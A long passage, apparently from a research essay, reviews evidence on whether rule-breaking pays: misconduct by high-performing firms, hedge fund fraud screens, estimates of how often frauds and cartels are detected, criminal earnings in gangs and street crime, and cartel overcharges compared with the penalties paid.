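If the principle describes real businesses, firms with the highest returns should break rules unusually often. In *Why "good" firms do bad things*, Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010) tested a similar prediction on manufacturers in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They found that firms were more likely to act illegally when they had performed better than their own targets or than outsiders expected. According to strategy+business' *Doing Well by Doing Bad*, the study covered 194 firms between 1990 and 1999 and measured success partly by return on assets and share price.

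Fame also seemed to matter, since the effect of beating outsiders' expectations was stronger for prominent firms, meaning those on *Fortune*'s list of most admired companies. These firms committed 382 of the 469 illegal acts in the sample, according to Pacific Standard's *Moral Dilemma of ‘What Have You Done For Me Lately?’*. The offences included environmental violations, anticompetitive conduct and fraud. The count is weak evidence unless we know what share of the sampled firms were prominent. The researchers also found offences by searching newspapers and legal newsletters, which may well cover famous firms more. Mishina told The State News (2009), Michigan State University's student newspaper, that the study could include only crimes that somebody had caught.

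Even if successful firms offend more, it may not be because offences made them successful. Mishina and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that managers who have done well fear falling short next time, and that some come to believe they can't fail. In this account success comes before the offence, whereas Beale and colleagues' argument holds only if the offence raises the return. A firm's overall profit is also a poor guide to what any one decision earned, because a large manufacturer makes thousands of decisions, most of them lawful.

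*When Do Firms Crack Under Pressure?*, a study of legal claims against S&P 1500 companies between 2000 and 2017, found by contrast that underperformance raised the risk of misconduct. The two findings could both be true if the strongest and weakest performers offend more than firms in the middle. But studies of firms that beat their targets have produced conflicting results, and nobody seems to have calculated anything like an unethical odds ratio for real business decisions.

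Hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions, look like a better test because investors can rank them by monthly return. In *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, Bollen and Pool (2012) compared funds that had faced charges or lawsuits with the rest, and found that those accused of fraudulent reporting or theft were more likely to show suspicious patterns in their returns. Luce (2019), in *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud*, reports that the sample included 8,770 funds, 195 of which had faced charges or lawsuits. Among the funds charged with reporting violations, 51% had returns that looked random, compared with 23% of funds with a clean record.

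Few of these warning signs of hedge fund fraud involve high returns. According to Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010), they include returns that are too smooth, too few losses, repeated figures, and returns that don't track any known investment strategy. A manager who invents results has good reason to make them steady, because steady returns look safe. These patterns can therefore help detect fraud, but they don't show that the best-performing funds commit it.

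One of the signs also has an innocent explanation. *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?* (Bollen and Pool, 2009) found that funds reported far more small gains than small losses. This imbalance disappeared in the three months before an audit, which suggests that managers were rounding small losses up. *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?* (Jorion and Schwarz) replies that performance fees produce the same imbalance, because funds charge them on gains but not on losses, which pushes small gains closer to zero. When Jorion and Schwarz added hypothetical fees to the returns of funds that charged none, the imbalance appeared there too. They also found a large imbalance in mutual funds that hold no shares, where managers can't manipulate the prices. Their explanation accounts for much of the imbalance, though it's less obvious why fees would stop mattering before an audit.

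The most direct evidence on returns suggests that fraudulent investment managers do not do better for their clients. *Predicting fraud by investment managers* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2012) used the disclosures that investment firms must file to estimate each firm's risk of fraud. An investor who avoided the riskiest 5% of firms would have escaped 29% of the fraud cases. The study found no evidence that riskier firms made up for the risk with better performance or lower fees. However, it had fund-level returns for only a minority of firms, according to an earlier version, *Finding Bernie Madoff*. Investors' returns also differ from managers' own gains, since a manager who steals from a fund may do very well while its clients do badly.

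### Inspecting the options at the top

If rule-breaking options collect at the top of a ranking, that is the best place to look for them. Checking every option by hand would cost too much, so Beale and colleagues propose that a firm or regulator rank a large sample by apparent return and have people examine only the highest few, which are also the options the program is most likely to use. The inspectors can learn what kinds of problem to expect and change the search to exclude them.

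The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already does something similar with hedge funds. Its head of enforcement told Congress that his staff were looking for funds that steadily beat market indexes by 3%, according to the legal commentary website JD Supra. The SEC (2011) then announced several cases from its Aberrational Performance Inquiry. In one, it accused a portfolio manager of giving false prices to the firm that valued his fund. It said the false prices overstated the fund's holdings by as much as $163 million and drew in at least $410 million of new money. The SEC (2012) brought a seventh case, against Yorkville Advisors, which it said its screening software had picked out.

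In the overvaluation cases, the high returns were allegedly fictitious. The misconduct raised the apparent return but earned the fund's investors nothing, so an investor who picked funds by reported performance was in the same position as a program that ranks options by A. The SEC's announcements don't give the number of funds it examined and cleared, so it's impossible to calculate how much more common misconduct was among the outliers.

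False alarms are a serious problem with any such screen. Bilney (2013), in a digest of *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, reports that almost half of the funds with a reporting violation had a higher risk score than 90% of the funds with a clean record. But 10% of the clean funds is about 860, while almost half of the 195 problem funds is fewer than 100. At least eight in nine of the funds above that score would therefore have had a clean record, although some of those may have been undetected frauds.

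Beale and colleagues also use the inspection to estimate η, the share of all options that break a rule. If inspectors find that a share p̂ of the top options break one, the estimate is:

η̂ = p̂ / [(1 − p̂)Υ + p̂]

Suppose they check the top 100 options, find 34 that break a rule, and believe Υ is 10. The formula gives 0.34 / (6.6 + 0.34), or about 5%.

The estimate can be far too low, because Υ describes the single best option, while the inspectors examine a larger group in which rule-breaking is less concentrated. In one of the paper's simulations, returns were bell-shaped, 10% of options were unethical, and the unethical options had an average advantage of half a standard deviation. The best of 10,000 options was unethical 41% of the time, which makes Υ about 6.4, but only 26% of the top 200 were unethical. Putting 6.4 and 26% into the formula gives an η of about 5%, half the true figure.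 When the unethical options had a 20% wider spread instead, the same calculation gives about 2%.

The paper offers a more careful method, which fits a curve to the returns of the top options to estimate how often the very best one is unethical. In the same two simulations, its estimates averaged 48% and 58%, against true values of 41% and 54%, but individual estimates varied widely. When the simulated returns had the fattest tails, a statistical test on the top 200 options could barely distinguish the ethical ones from the unethical ones. Beale and colleagues warn against putting much faith in the precision of these estimates.

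Choosing a lawful option takes much less work than estimating η. An inspector can start at the top of the ranking, reject each option that breaks a rule and stop at the first that doesn't. If about 36% of the options near the top break a rule, as in the search of a million options, the inspector needs fewer than two checks on average. The main weakness is that the inspector may miss violations. One who misses a fifth of them would still approve a rule-breaking option about 10% of the time, twice the share of rule-breaking options in the full set.

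## How often offenders are caught

The detection probability is the number of offences discovered divided by the number committed, and the authorities know only the first number. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an empirical study in the *Texas Law Review*, notes that two US agencies publish detailed statistics on ordinary crime every year, but the government does not try to measure corporate crime. Researchers therefore have to estimate the number of hidden offences indirectly, using assumptions that are hard to check.

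### Random audits

The most direct way to estimate how often offenders are caught is to inspect people at random. Ordinary tax audits concentrate on returns that look suspicious, so they reveal little about everyone else. The US Internal Revenue Service also audits a random sample of returns. Because the sample resembles the whole population, researchers can use it to estimate the total amount of cheating, then calculate what share ordinary enforcement uncovers.

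This works only if the auditors find most of the cheating in the returns they inspect. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) compares random audits with records from other enforcement work. It finds that random audits miss most evasion through offshore accounts and through pass-through businesses, whose owners pay tax on the profits personally. After correcting for this, it estimates that the bottom half of earners fail to report about 7% of their income and the top 1% more than 20%. About six percentage points of the figure for the top 1% are sophisticated evasion that random audits don't detect. Those six points depend on a model of how rich people hide income, so they are much less certain than the audit results.

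### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

The collapse of the energy company Enron in late 2001 led to something like a random audit of companies for fraud, which nobody normally carries out. Enron had hidden its losses, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon after. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, and all its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look hard for old frauds, and so did journalists and investors betting that share prices would fall.

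In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) compared the frauds that came to light at Andersen's former clients, which were under intense scrutiny, with those at other companies. As a hypothetical example, fraud might come to light at 3% of the former clients and 1% of the other companies. If the two groups were equally dishonest, ordinary scrutiny catches a third of what intense scrutiny catches. If intense scrutiny also catches every fraud, the probability of detection under ordinary scrutiny is one third.

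The final estimate, which Admati and colleagues cite, is that a third of frauds are caught, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The 2014 draft put the share at a quarter. The final estimate is based on data from 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, and covers frauds that began before December 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003.

The assumption that Andersen's clients and other companies were equally dishonest looks reasonable. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients did no worse on eight measures of misconduct, and by 2004–2006 the two groups were again about equally likely to be exposed. The assumption that scrutiny exposed all fraud is much less plausible. Any fraud it missed makes the true probability of detection lower, so a third is better treated as an upper limit.

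The estimate also depends on what counts as fraud. The one-third figure combines 21 frauds that auditors exposed with 168 corrections to published accounts, which need not involve intent to deceive. The figure was 47% for the wider class of frauds that led shareholders to sue. The researchers trust that figure less, because a new auditor has no particular reason to discover, for example, that a client was fixing prices.

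### How long cartels last

Cartels have had no comparable burst of scrutiny, so researchers work from the lifetimes of the cartels that authorities discovered. If most were short-lived, the authorities presumably found them quickly. The simplest model assumes that a cartel faces the same risk of ending at every moment, which makes the annual rate one divided by the average lifetime in years. An average lifetime of six years implies a rate of about 17% a year.

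*Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) used this method on American cases from 1961 to 1988 and estimated that the authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) estimated about 13% for cartels that the European Commission had convicted since 1969, and *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) estimated 10.7% for Spain. The newest estimate, from *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026), is 18% to 31% for Peru, based on cases from 1992 to 2024.

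Peru's figure is the highest, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Peru has the best investigators. The method treats every short-lived cartel as a sign of good detection, even if it ended because its members fell out. The method also assumes that a ten-year-old cartel is no easier to find than a new one.

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used a different method, borrowed from ecology. To count the fish in a pond, a biologist can catch 100, mark them, put them back and later catch another 50. If 10 of the 50 carry a mark, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. Ormosi applied this method to firms in European cartels, looking for those that the authorities had caught more than once. A firm caught in the first and third periods but not the second was evidently still in business during the second, so the authorities may have missed it then.

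Unlike the lifetime method, this method allows the detection rate to change over time. According to García-Verdugo and colleagues, Ormosi's later results mostly fell between 10% and 20%. But a firm that wasn't caught in the second period may have been competing honestly rather than escaping detection. Repeat offenders may also not be typical. In the United States, *Corporate Crime and Punishment* found that public companies prosecuted more than once between 2001 and 2018 were much larger than those prosecuted once. Ormosi also treats the result as an upper bound, since firms that the authorities never catch are presumably harder to catch than those they do.

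### Annual and lifetime risk

All these cartel figures are annual, so the risk builds up over time. A cartel with a 15% chance of being caught each year has about a 62% chance of being caught within six years (1 − 0.85⁶).

People often mistake the yearly chance of detection for the share of cartels that are ever caught. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us…?*, quote an article that took the American estimate to mean that the authorities detect only 13% to 17% of cartels. Ormosi's estimate is also a yearly rate, but Ormosi writes in the summary that "less than one-fifth of all cartels are discovered". At 20% a year, the authorities would catch about 74% of cartels that would otherwise have lasted six years.

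Mixing up the annual and lifetime chances of detection leads to the wrong fine. García-Verdugo and colleagues apply the usual rule for a deterrent fine year by year, dividing the annual illegal profit by the annual chance of detection. A cartel that makes 100 a year and faces a 15% annual risk would be deterred by a fine of about 667. Using lifetime figures for both profit and detection gives the same fine. A cartel that plans to run for six years will last 4.15 years on average, because discovery may cut it short, so it expects to gain 415. Its chance of being caught within the six years is 62%, so the expected fine is also 415. But dividing the full six years' profit by the annual 15% would give a fine of 4,000, six times too high, and dividing a single year's profit by the lifetime 62% would give 161, less than a quarter of what is needed.

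Even 62% is an upper limit, because cartels also collapse on their own, such as when members cheat on each other or a new competitor arrives. Harrington and Wei show that we can estimate the chance that a cartel ends from the lifetimes of discovered cartels, but we can't tell why it ends. If a cartel has a chance k of collapsing in a given year and a chance q of being discovered while active, it survives the year with probability (1 − k)(1 − q). Many combinations of k and q give the same survival rate. In each row of the table, 15% of cartels end every year, and the authorities are as likely to discover a cartel that has just collapsed as an active one.

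| Annual chance of discovery | Annual chance of collapse | Caught within six years | Ever caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 42% | 67% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 21% | 33% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 4% | 7% |

A researcher who knew only how long discovered cartels lasted couldn't tell these rows apart. Harrington admits making the same error in earlier work by treating 15% as the chance of being caught. Economists have also used these studies in an American court to argue that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected, which may be true but doesn't follow from the studies.

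Discovered cartels may also differ from the rest. Unstable cartels tend to collapse before anyone notices them, so the average lifespan of discovered cartels can overstate the average for all cartels. Cartels that are easy to discover have the opposite effect, because they are over-represented and short-lived. In Harrington and Wei's simulations, these biases usually changed the average by less than 20%. They estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered, or both.

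One way to separate the two causes is to study legal cartels. Finland allowed most cartels until the early 1990s and kept a public register of them. In *Cartels Uncovered*, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen studied 193 Finnish manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990. For most years they couldn't tell whether an industry had a cartel, so they used a model that treats a cartel's presence as a hidden state. In their main model, a cartel had an 88% chance of continuing from one year to the next, so about 12% ended each year without any threat of punishment.

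If illegal American cartels collapsed at that rate, an overall ending rate of 17% would imply an annual discovery rate of only about 6%. A second version of the Finnish model puts the continuation rate at 94%, which would raise the discovery rate to about 12%. The comparison is rough. Illegal cartels may collapse more often because they can't write down and register their agreements, but the threat of fines may also keep the least stable ones from forming. Still, the comparison suggests that the usual figure of 15% is too high.

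### Whether the biggest offences are easier to find

A search for the most profitable option selects schemes with unusually large rewards, and their chance of detection may differ from the average. Large schemes usually involve more victims and more people who might talk. Harrington and Wei expect the risk of detection to depend on the number of firms in a cartel and on who its customers are, since a factory that buys steel every week is more likely than a shopper to notice price fixing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that journalists stood to gain a reputation from exposing fraud only in large cases.

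On the other hand, a large gain can pay for better concealment. In Guyton and colleagues' model of tax evasion, hiding income well has a fixed cost, such as the cost of setting up an offshore structure, so it is worthwhile only for people with a lot to hide. High audit rates give the rich a further reason to pay that cost. The largest evaders could then be the hardest to catch, even though the authorities audit them most.

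Company size doesn't clearly predict detection either. When Dyck and colleagues repeated the Andersen comparison on smaller listed companies, the detection rate for frauds that led to shareholder lawsuits was 29%, compared with 47% at large ones. Lawyers have less to gain by suing a small company. But for corrections to published accounts, the rate was higher at small companies (42%) than at large ones (34%).

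The best available evidence on cartels is indirect. In *Does enforcement deter cartels?*, Bos, Davies and colleagues compared how much illegal cartels and past legal cartels raised prices. Very small and very large overcharges were both rarer among the illegal cartels, which they interpret as tentative evidence of deterrence. A cartel with little to gain may not be worth the risk, and one that could charge far more may hold back to avoid attention. If so, the most profitable version of the offence carries a higher risk. But the comparison includes only illegal cartels that were discovered, so very profitable ones could also be missing because they are good at hiding.

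Davies and Ormosi estimate the harm cartels do rather than the number of cartels. On their cautious assumptions, undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones, so detected cartels account for at most a third of the total. None of these studies measures how the probability of detection changes with the offender's profit, which a firm would need to know to value its most profitable rule-breaking option correctly.

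### Informers and confessions

Detection often depends on people who already know about the offence. In the American fraud cases, Dyck and colleagues found that employees, the media and industry regulators mattered more in exposing fraud than auditors, investors or the SEC. People were more likely to come forward if they had inside information or could earn a reward. In July 2025 the US Department of Justice began offering rewards for reporting cartels. According to Financier Worldwide's *Cartel hunt*, an informant whose evidence leads to a criminal fine of at least $1 million can now normally expect 15% to 30% of it. On a fine of $100 million, that is at least $15 million, which gives any employee who knows about a cartel a strong incentive to report it.

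Firms themselves get a similar offer through leniency, which lowers the penalty for cartel members that confess. Peru's experience shows how much the terms matter. It introduced leniency in 1996, but confessing firms still risked criminal prosecution, and none applied under that law. Peru removed the criminal penalty in 2008, and its competition authority had received 27 applications by 2022, as Galano and García Oré recount.

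It is less clear whether leniency makes cartels more likely to be caught. Ormosi cites a 2009 study by Miller, which found that the American leniency programme of 1993 raised the detection rate. But *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's study of over 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that stronger amnesty had no significant effect on when cartels broke up. Both findings could be right, because a firm whose cartel has already collapsed has no future profits to lose by confessing. Leniency might therefore raise detection mainly by prompting confessions about cartels that have already ended.

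Firms have also been confessing less. *The future of leniency programmes* (OECD, 2023) reports that leniency applications in OECD member countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. There may be fewer cartels to report, or members may be less afraid of being caught if they keep quiet.

### From discovery to punishment

Prosecutors can decline to act on misconduct that has been discovered, although we have assumed so far that discovery always leads to punishment. The US Department of Justice filed 29% fewer corporate prosecutions in 2014 than in 2004, and in 2018 corporate convictions fell to 99, the lowest number on record. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* found that reports of suspected misconduct rose over roughly the same decade. Banks flagged more suspicious transactions involving their own staff, and the SEC received more tips from whistleblowers. Some of the increase may reflect greater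 awareness of rewards and complaint systems, but it makes it unlikely that convictions fell because misconduct did.

American policy has since become more generous to companies that confess. In May 2025 the Department of Justice's criminal division guaranteed that it would not charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan went further in 2026, as Admati and colleagues describe. Under their policy, a company that reports its own fraud can avoid prosecution, fines and forfeiture if it makes "reasonable best efforts" to compensate the victims, even if senior managers took part or the press had already exposed the fraud.

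Such policies can raise the detection probability without raising the expected penalty. The firm in the first example has a 20% chance of detection and a fine of 150, so its expected fine is 30. If self-reporting doubles the chance of detection but half of the detected offenders pay no fine, the expected fine is still 30. The older estimates of detection are a poor guide to these conditions because Bryant and Eckard's cases end in 1988 and the European ones in 2007.

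## What street and organised crime earns

Researchers know more about the earnings of thieves and drug dealers than about the profits from most corporate offences, mainly because they can ask the offenders. In one case they also obtained a gang's accounts.

### A gang's accounts

*An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances* (Levitt and Venkatesh, 2000) examines four years of financial records from a Chicago gang. Members' pay averaged about $6 an hour at the start and $11 by the end, somewhat more than they could have earned legally. The local leader made $50,000 to $130,000 a year and his officers about $1,000 a month each, but street sellers earned less than the minimum wage for most of the period.

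About 7% of members died violently each year, so a young man who stayed for four years had a one-in-four chance of being killed. The extra pay was far too small to make up for that risk. A member who worked 1,000 hours a year for $3 an hour more than a lawful job paid would be accepting a 7% risk of death for an extra $3,000 a year, which implies that he valued his life at about $43,000.

These accounts cover a single gang, but newer evidence from Chicago also points to low pay. Kapustin, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *Employment and Earnings of Men at High Risk of Gun Violence*, asked men there about their lawful and criminal work. Two-thirds did only criminal work or only lawful work, and the median man in each group earned about the minimum wage. Men who did both typically earned more.

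Some gangs elsewhere pay much better. In Medellín, Colombia, most gangs have 15 to 45 salaried members who sell drugs. A middle-ranking member, typically in his twenties, can be in the top half or even the top quarter of the city's earners (Blattman, Rodriguez-Uribe and Tobón, 2024, *Who expects to join criminal gangs and why?*).

### Pay by the hour and by the year

Crime can pay well by the hour and still bring in very little over a year. *Crime and Work* (Fagan and Freeman, 1999) reviews a 1989 survey in which young people in Boston made an average of $19 an hour from crime, compared with $5.60 after tax from lawful work. Those who offended only occasionally made $88 an hour but just $752 a year, from less than nine hours of crime. Those who offended at least once a week made $5,376 a year, but only $9.75 an hour. An easy theft may pay very well for ten minutes' work, but thieves who look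 for more seem to find worse opportunities.

Fagan and Freeman conclude that unskilled young men earn more per hour from crime than from lawful work, even after accounting for prison. Wilson and Abrahamse (1992), in *Does Crime Pay?*, judged crime less profitable. They estimated the yearly criminal income of prison inmates in California, Michigan and Texas from victims' typical losses from each type of crime, adjusted for the days the inmates had spent locked up, and compared the result with what lawful work would have paid.

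Crime paid less than work for most mid-rate offenders, those between the 25th and 75th percentiles for number of crimes. Car thieves were the only mid-rate group who earned more from crime. Crime paid more than work for most high-rate offenders, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles. But high-rate burglars and thieves made only $5,711 a year in 1988 dollars, and mid-rate ones made $2,368. Because the comparison leaves out drug sales, the most lucrative crime in the sample, it probably somewhat understates how well crime paid.

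### A few high earners

Averages are a poor guide to what most offenders earn. Loughran, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *The Returns to Criminal Capital*, followed 1,354 serious young offenders for three years. Only 37% ever reported any illegal income, and more than half of those reported it in only one of the six half-year periods.

| | Median from crime | Average from crime | Median from lawful work | Average from lawful work |
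|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington drug dealers, per month | $721 | $1,799 | $715 | $1,046 |
| Serious young offenders, per week worked | $422 | $929 | $245 | $290 |

The crime figures for Washington cover only drug sales, and the lawful earnings figures cover only the 75% of dealers who reported any. In both groups, average earnings from crime are more than twice the median, because a minority earn a great deal. A quarter of the young offenders' weekly figures were $102 or less, and a quarter were $1,000 or more. Fagan and Freeman report that 29% of gang members who sold drugs in Milwaukee said they made no more than they could have earned in an unskilled job. Only three of the 73 had ever made more than $10,000 in a month.

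When pay is this uneven, criminals can be over-represented among the top earners even if crime pays less on average. Suppose 5% of a group of young men live by crime and average $220 a week, while the other 95% average $290 from lawful work. Suppose also that the criminals' pay is as uneven as the young offenders' illegal pay, that the workers' pay is as uneven as the offenders' lawful pay, and that the logarithm of pay in each group follows a bell curve. About 1.6% of the criminals would then earn over $1,500 a week, compared with 0.09% of the workers, and criminals would make up nearly half of everyone earning that much.

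This comparison applies only to people with poor prospects of earning money legally. The leader of the Chicago gang earned about as much as a successful lawyer, and the owner of a chain of shops could earn far more. Across a whole economy, most of the highest incomes may well be earned legally.

### Who earns the most

Skill seems to explain some of the differences in criminal earnings. In *When crime pays*, McCarthy and Hagan (2001) studied about 475 homeless youths in Toronto and Vancouver to identify the traits of successful drug sellers. Sellers made about $101 a day on average, while other homeless youths made $37 a day from lawful work, according to UC Davis. The most successful sellers had a strong desire to succeed, took risks, specialised and worked with others. Specialising and cooperating paid best for sellers who were also competent, meaning able, dependable and self-confident.

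Experience matters too, but perhaps only for offenders who have a lot of it. In the study by Loughran and colleagues, offenders who had committed more than 110 money-making crimes earned around $1,200 a week, compared with about $440 for those who had committed 20 or fewer. Some of that gap could exist because people who are bad at crime quit. After a statistical correction for who takes part, the most experienced offenders still earned about twice as much as beginners, but any difference between beginners and those with 21 to 110 crimes was within the margin of error.

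Offenders from a higher social class also seem more likely to succeed in crime. *Social Class and Criminal Achievement* (Charest et al., 2012) found this pattern in the reconstructed monthly incomes of 195 offenders over the three years before they went to prison. If so, many of the people best placed to make money illegally also have good lawful options, so crime has to pay more to attract them.

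### Whether thieves follow prices

Wilson and Abrahamse found that the more crimes inmates committed, the less they earned from crime for each day they spent in prison. They inferred that career criminals take opportunities as they arise rather than trying to maximise their net return. If thieves ignored returns entirely, though, the value of the loot would have little effect on what they steal.

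Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin (2019), in *The Changing Returns to Crime*, compared London police records of stolen property from 2002 to 2012 with shop prices for 44 kinds of consumer goods. When the price of a good rose by 10%, thefts of it rose by about 3.5%, mostly within three months. Metal thefts rose by over 10% for every 10% rise in the price of metal. *Criminals' Response To Changing Crime Lucre* found that cargo thefts also rose, by about 12% over seven months, when prices rose by 10%.

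Draca and colleagues also checked a national survey of crime victims and found little sign that the pattern arose because victims are more likely to report expensive losses to the police. Rising demand could also distort the results, since it raises a good's price and puts more of it in people's homes. The metal results largely avoid this problem because world markets set metal prices.

Thieves therefore move towards goods with higher returns, which is a crude version of searching for the best option. But a burglar who takes a laptop instead of a radio because it sells for more may still earn less in a year than a cleaner. Total property crime in London fell by 35% over the period, and changes in prices account for only about 10% to 15% of that fall.

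### Why people still take the work

Levitt and Venkatesh think that people accept low pay in a gang mainly because they hope to be promoted and eventually earn a leader's income. Yet a recruit who waits four years for promotion has a one-in-four chance of dying first, and a burglar who works alone has no prospect of promotion. Levitt and Venkatesh conclude that money alone can't explain why people join gangs.

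Poor alternatives probably explain more. *Living on the Edge* (2013) found that in the slums of Rio de Janeiro, young people from poorer backgrounds were more likely to join drug gangs, and that pay inside the gang didn't depend on education. Crime can also fit around lawful work, as about a third of the young offenders who reported illegal income to Loughran and colleagues had also held a lawful job in the same half-year. Some needed cash urgently, since 46% of those with illegal income showed signs of drug dependency, compared with 18% of the rest.

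Offenders seem to demand extra money for the risks they perceive. Viscusi (1986) used a survey in which black inner-city youths reported their criminal income and how risky they thought crime was. He estimated that half to two-thirds of that income compensated them for the risk of arrest, conviction and prison. On that estimate, a youth who made $1,600 a year from crime gained only about $530 to $800 beyond the amount that compensated him for the risk.

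This compensation depends on the risk that offenders perceive, which may differ greatly from the actual risk. In an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Santiago Tobón, who studies gangs in Medellín, said gang members mislead recruits about their likely earnings and their chances of dying or going to prison. The most successful people often move out of poor neighbourhoods, so those who remain can also make lawful careers look worse than they are. Inmates in Wilson and Abrahamse's study believed crime paid them much more than it did.

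Even well-informed offenders may want things besides money, such as excitement or status. Fagan and Freeman cite Viscusi's estimate that equalising lawful and criminal pay would deter only one in six of the youths who committed crimes.

### How far to trust the figures

Apart from the gang's accounts, almost all these figures depend on what offenders told researchers, and they could be too high or too low. Inmates may exaggerate their success, as Wilson and Abrahamse concluded, while young people may hide some of their crimes in surveys. Viscusi thought young people hid so much that he tripled their reported criminal income.

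*On the Reliability and Validity of Self-Reported Illegal Earnings* (Nguyen and Loughran, 2017) checked what offenders said they earned from crime in two surveys more than 30 years apart, one of 585 people and the other of 1,509. Different measures of the same person's earnings broadly agreed, and both surveys ranked types of crime in the same order by pay. But people could misreport their earnings in the same way each time. According to The Journalist's Resource, the answers were acceptably consistent only after the researchers excluded very high and very low amounts. Excluding them is sensible for estimating typical pay, but the very high amounts determine how often crime appears among the best-paid options.

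Like court files, the samples probably miss the most careful offenders, such as a smuggler who runs his business from an office and has never faced a charge. Some of these offenders may be among the highest earners.

### Why companies may differ

Corporate crime differs from street crime most clearly in scale. A thief seems to earn less per hour as he commits more crimes, because each one takes time and he does the easiest first. A company that adds a small illegal charge to every bill can collect it from a million customers with hardly any extra work. It already has the customers, staff and bank accounts that a street offender lacks, and its managers are unlikely to be shot in a dispute over sales territory.

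A company usually has much better lawful options than a young man who can't find steady work. An offence that earns several times the minimum wage for a few hours a month would attract him but waste a manager's time. The company also has more to lose from a conviction, because its lawful business depends on the trust of customers and lenders.

Drug gangs are most like companies in how they divide the proceeds. In the Chicago gang, the leader earned far more than any other member, while the street sellers did the most dangerous work for less than the minimum wage. Crime can therefore be profitable for the person in charge even when it is a bad job for most of the people who do it.

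## Fines compared with profits: price-fixing, pollution, unpaid wages and drug marketing

Companies don't publish what they earned from breaking a rule, so researchers estimate the gain and compare it with what the company later paid. They have done this most carefully for price-fixing and air pollution. The gain from unpaid wages is easier to work out because it is the money that workers didn't get. For illegal drug marketing, most comparisons use the drug's sales, which are a poor substitute for profit.

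### What a cartel gains

The usual starting point is the overcharge, the percentage by which a cartel raises its price above what buyers would otherwise have paid. Nobody can observe the price without the cartel, so economists estimate it from prices before and after the cartel, from a similar market without one, or from the firms' costs.

Connor and Lande (2012), in *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy*, gathered 1,517 estimates of cartel overcharges from more than 200 publications. The median overcharge was 23%, but the mean was 49% because a few cartels raised prices enormously. They also found 25 American cases with a court verdict on the overcharge, where the median was 22%.

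American sentencing guidelines assume that the average gain from price-fixing is only 10% of the selling price. The American Antitrust Institute (2013), a research and advocacy group where Connor and Lande both held posts, asked the US Sentencing Commission to at least double that figure. Connor and Lande repeated the request in *Does Crime Pay? Cartel Penalties and Profits* (2019).

The true overcharges may be lower than these estimates. Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2013), in *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?*, prefer a median of about 14%, which Boyer and a co-author obtained by correcting an updated version of the same collection for publication bias and other errors.

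An overcharge is also larger than the cartel's added profit if customers buy less at the higher price. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, and firms sell 1,000 units at $110 for a profit of $10,000. They form a cartel and raise the price by 20%, to $132. If they still sell 1,000 units, their profit rises by $22,000, which is 17% of the cartel's sales revenue. If they sell only 600, the cartel overcharges customers by $13,200 but loses the $4,000 it used to earn on the other 400 units. Its profit then rises by $9,200, which is 12% of its revenue and about 70% of the overcharge.

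Allain and colleagues use a general formula for this. If k is the overcharge, m the normal markup over cost, and ε (epsilon) the percentage of sales the cartel loses for each 1% it adds to the price, then:

gain ÷ sales = k[(1 + m)(1 − εk) − εm] ÷ [(1 + m)(1 + k)(1 − εk)]

In the example with lost customers, k is 0.2, m is 0.1 and ε is 2.

### Whether American cartels pay

Connor and Lande compared overcharges and penalties for 75 international cartels that the United States had punished since 1990. They counted fines on companies and executives, payments to customers who sued, and time in prison or under house arrest, which they valued at $6 million a year. They left out what the cartels earned and paid in other countries.

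One of the 75 fixed the price of lysine, an additive in animal feed. Early in the conspiracy, the FBI taped a vice president of the agribusiness company Archer-Daniels-Midland saying that the agreement would bring its members $200 million a year. More than 70 agents raided the company's headquarters and several executives' homes in June 1995.

| The lysine cartel in the United States | Millions of 2010 dollars |
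|---|---|
| Overcharge to direct buyers, with interest | 120 |
| Fines | 114 |
| Payments to customers who sued | 99 |
| 99 months of prison, at $500,000 a month | 50 |
| Total penalties | 263 |

The conspirators lost more than twice what they had taken from American buyers, but the crime could still have been a good bet at the start. Connor and Lande put the chance that the authorities detect and convict a cartel at 20% to 24%, which makes the expected penalty $53 million to $63 million, about half the overcharge. The expected penalty would have cancelled out the overcharge only if the chance of conviction had been at least 46%.

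Most of the other cartels were punished less severely. Connor and Lande report a median overcharge of about 19% of sales and a median penalty of about 17%, but the two medians can come from different cartels, so they don't show what share of its overcharge the typical cartel paid in penalties. They also compare each cartel's penalties with the amount needed for deterrence, and those figures imply that the typical cartel paid only about half of its overcharge. If its profit was 70% of the overcharge, as in the example with lost customers, it still made money after paying the penalties.

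The largest cartels seem to have done best. Together, the 75 cartels overcharged American buyers by $182 billion and paid about $26 billion in fines and settlements, or 14% of the overcharge.

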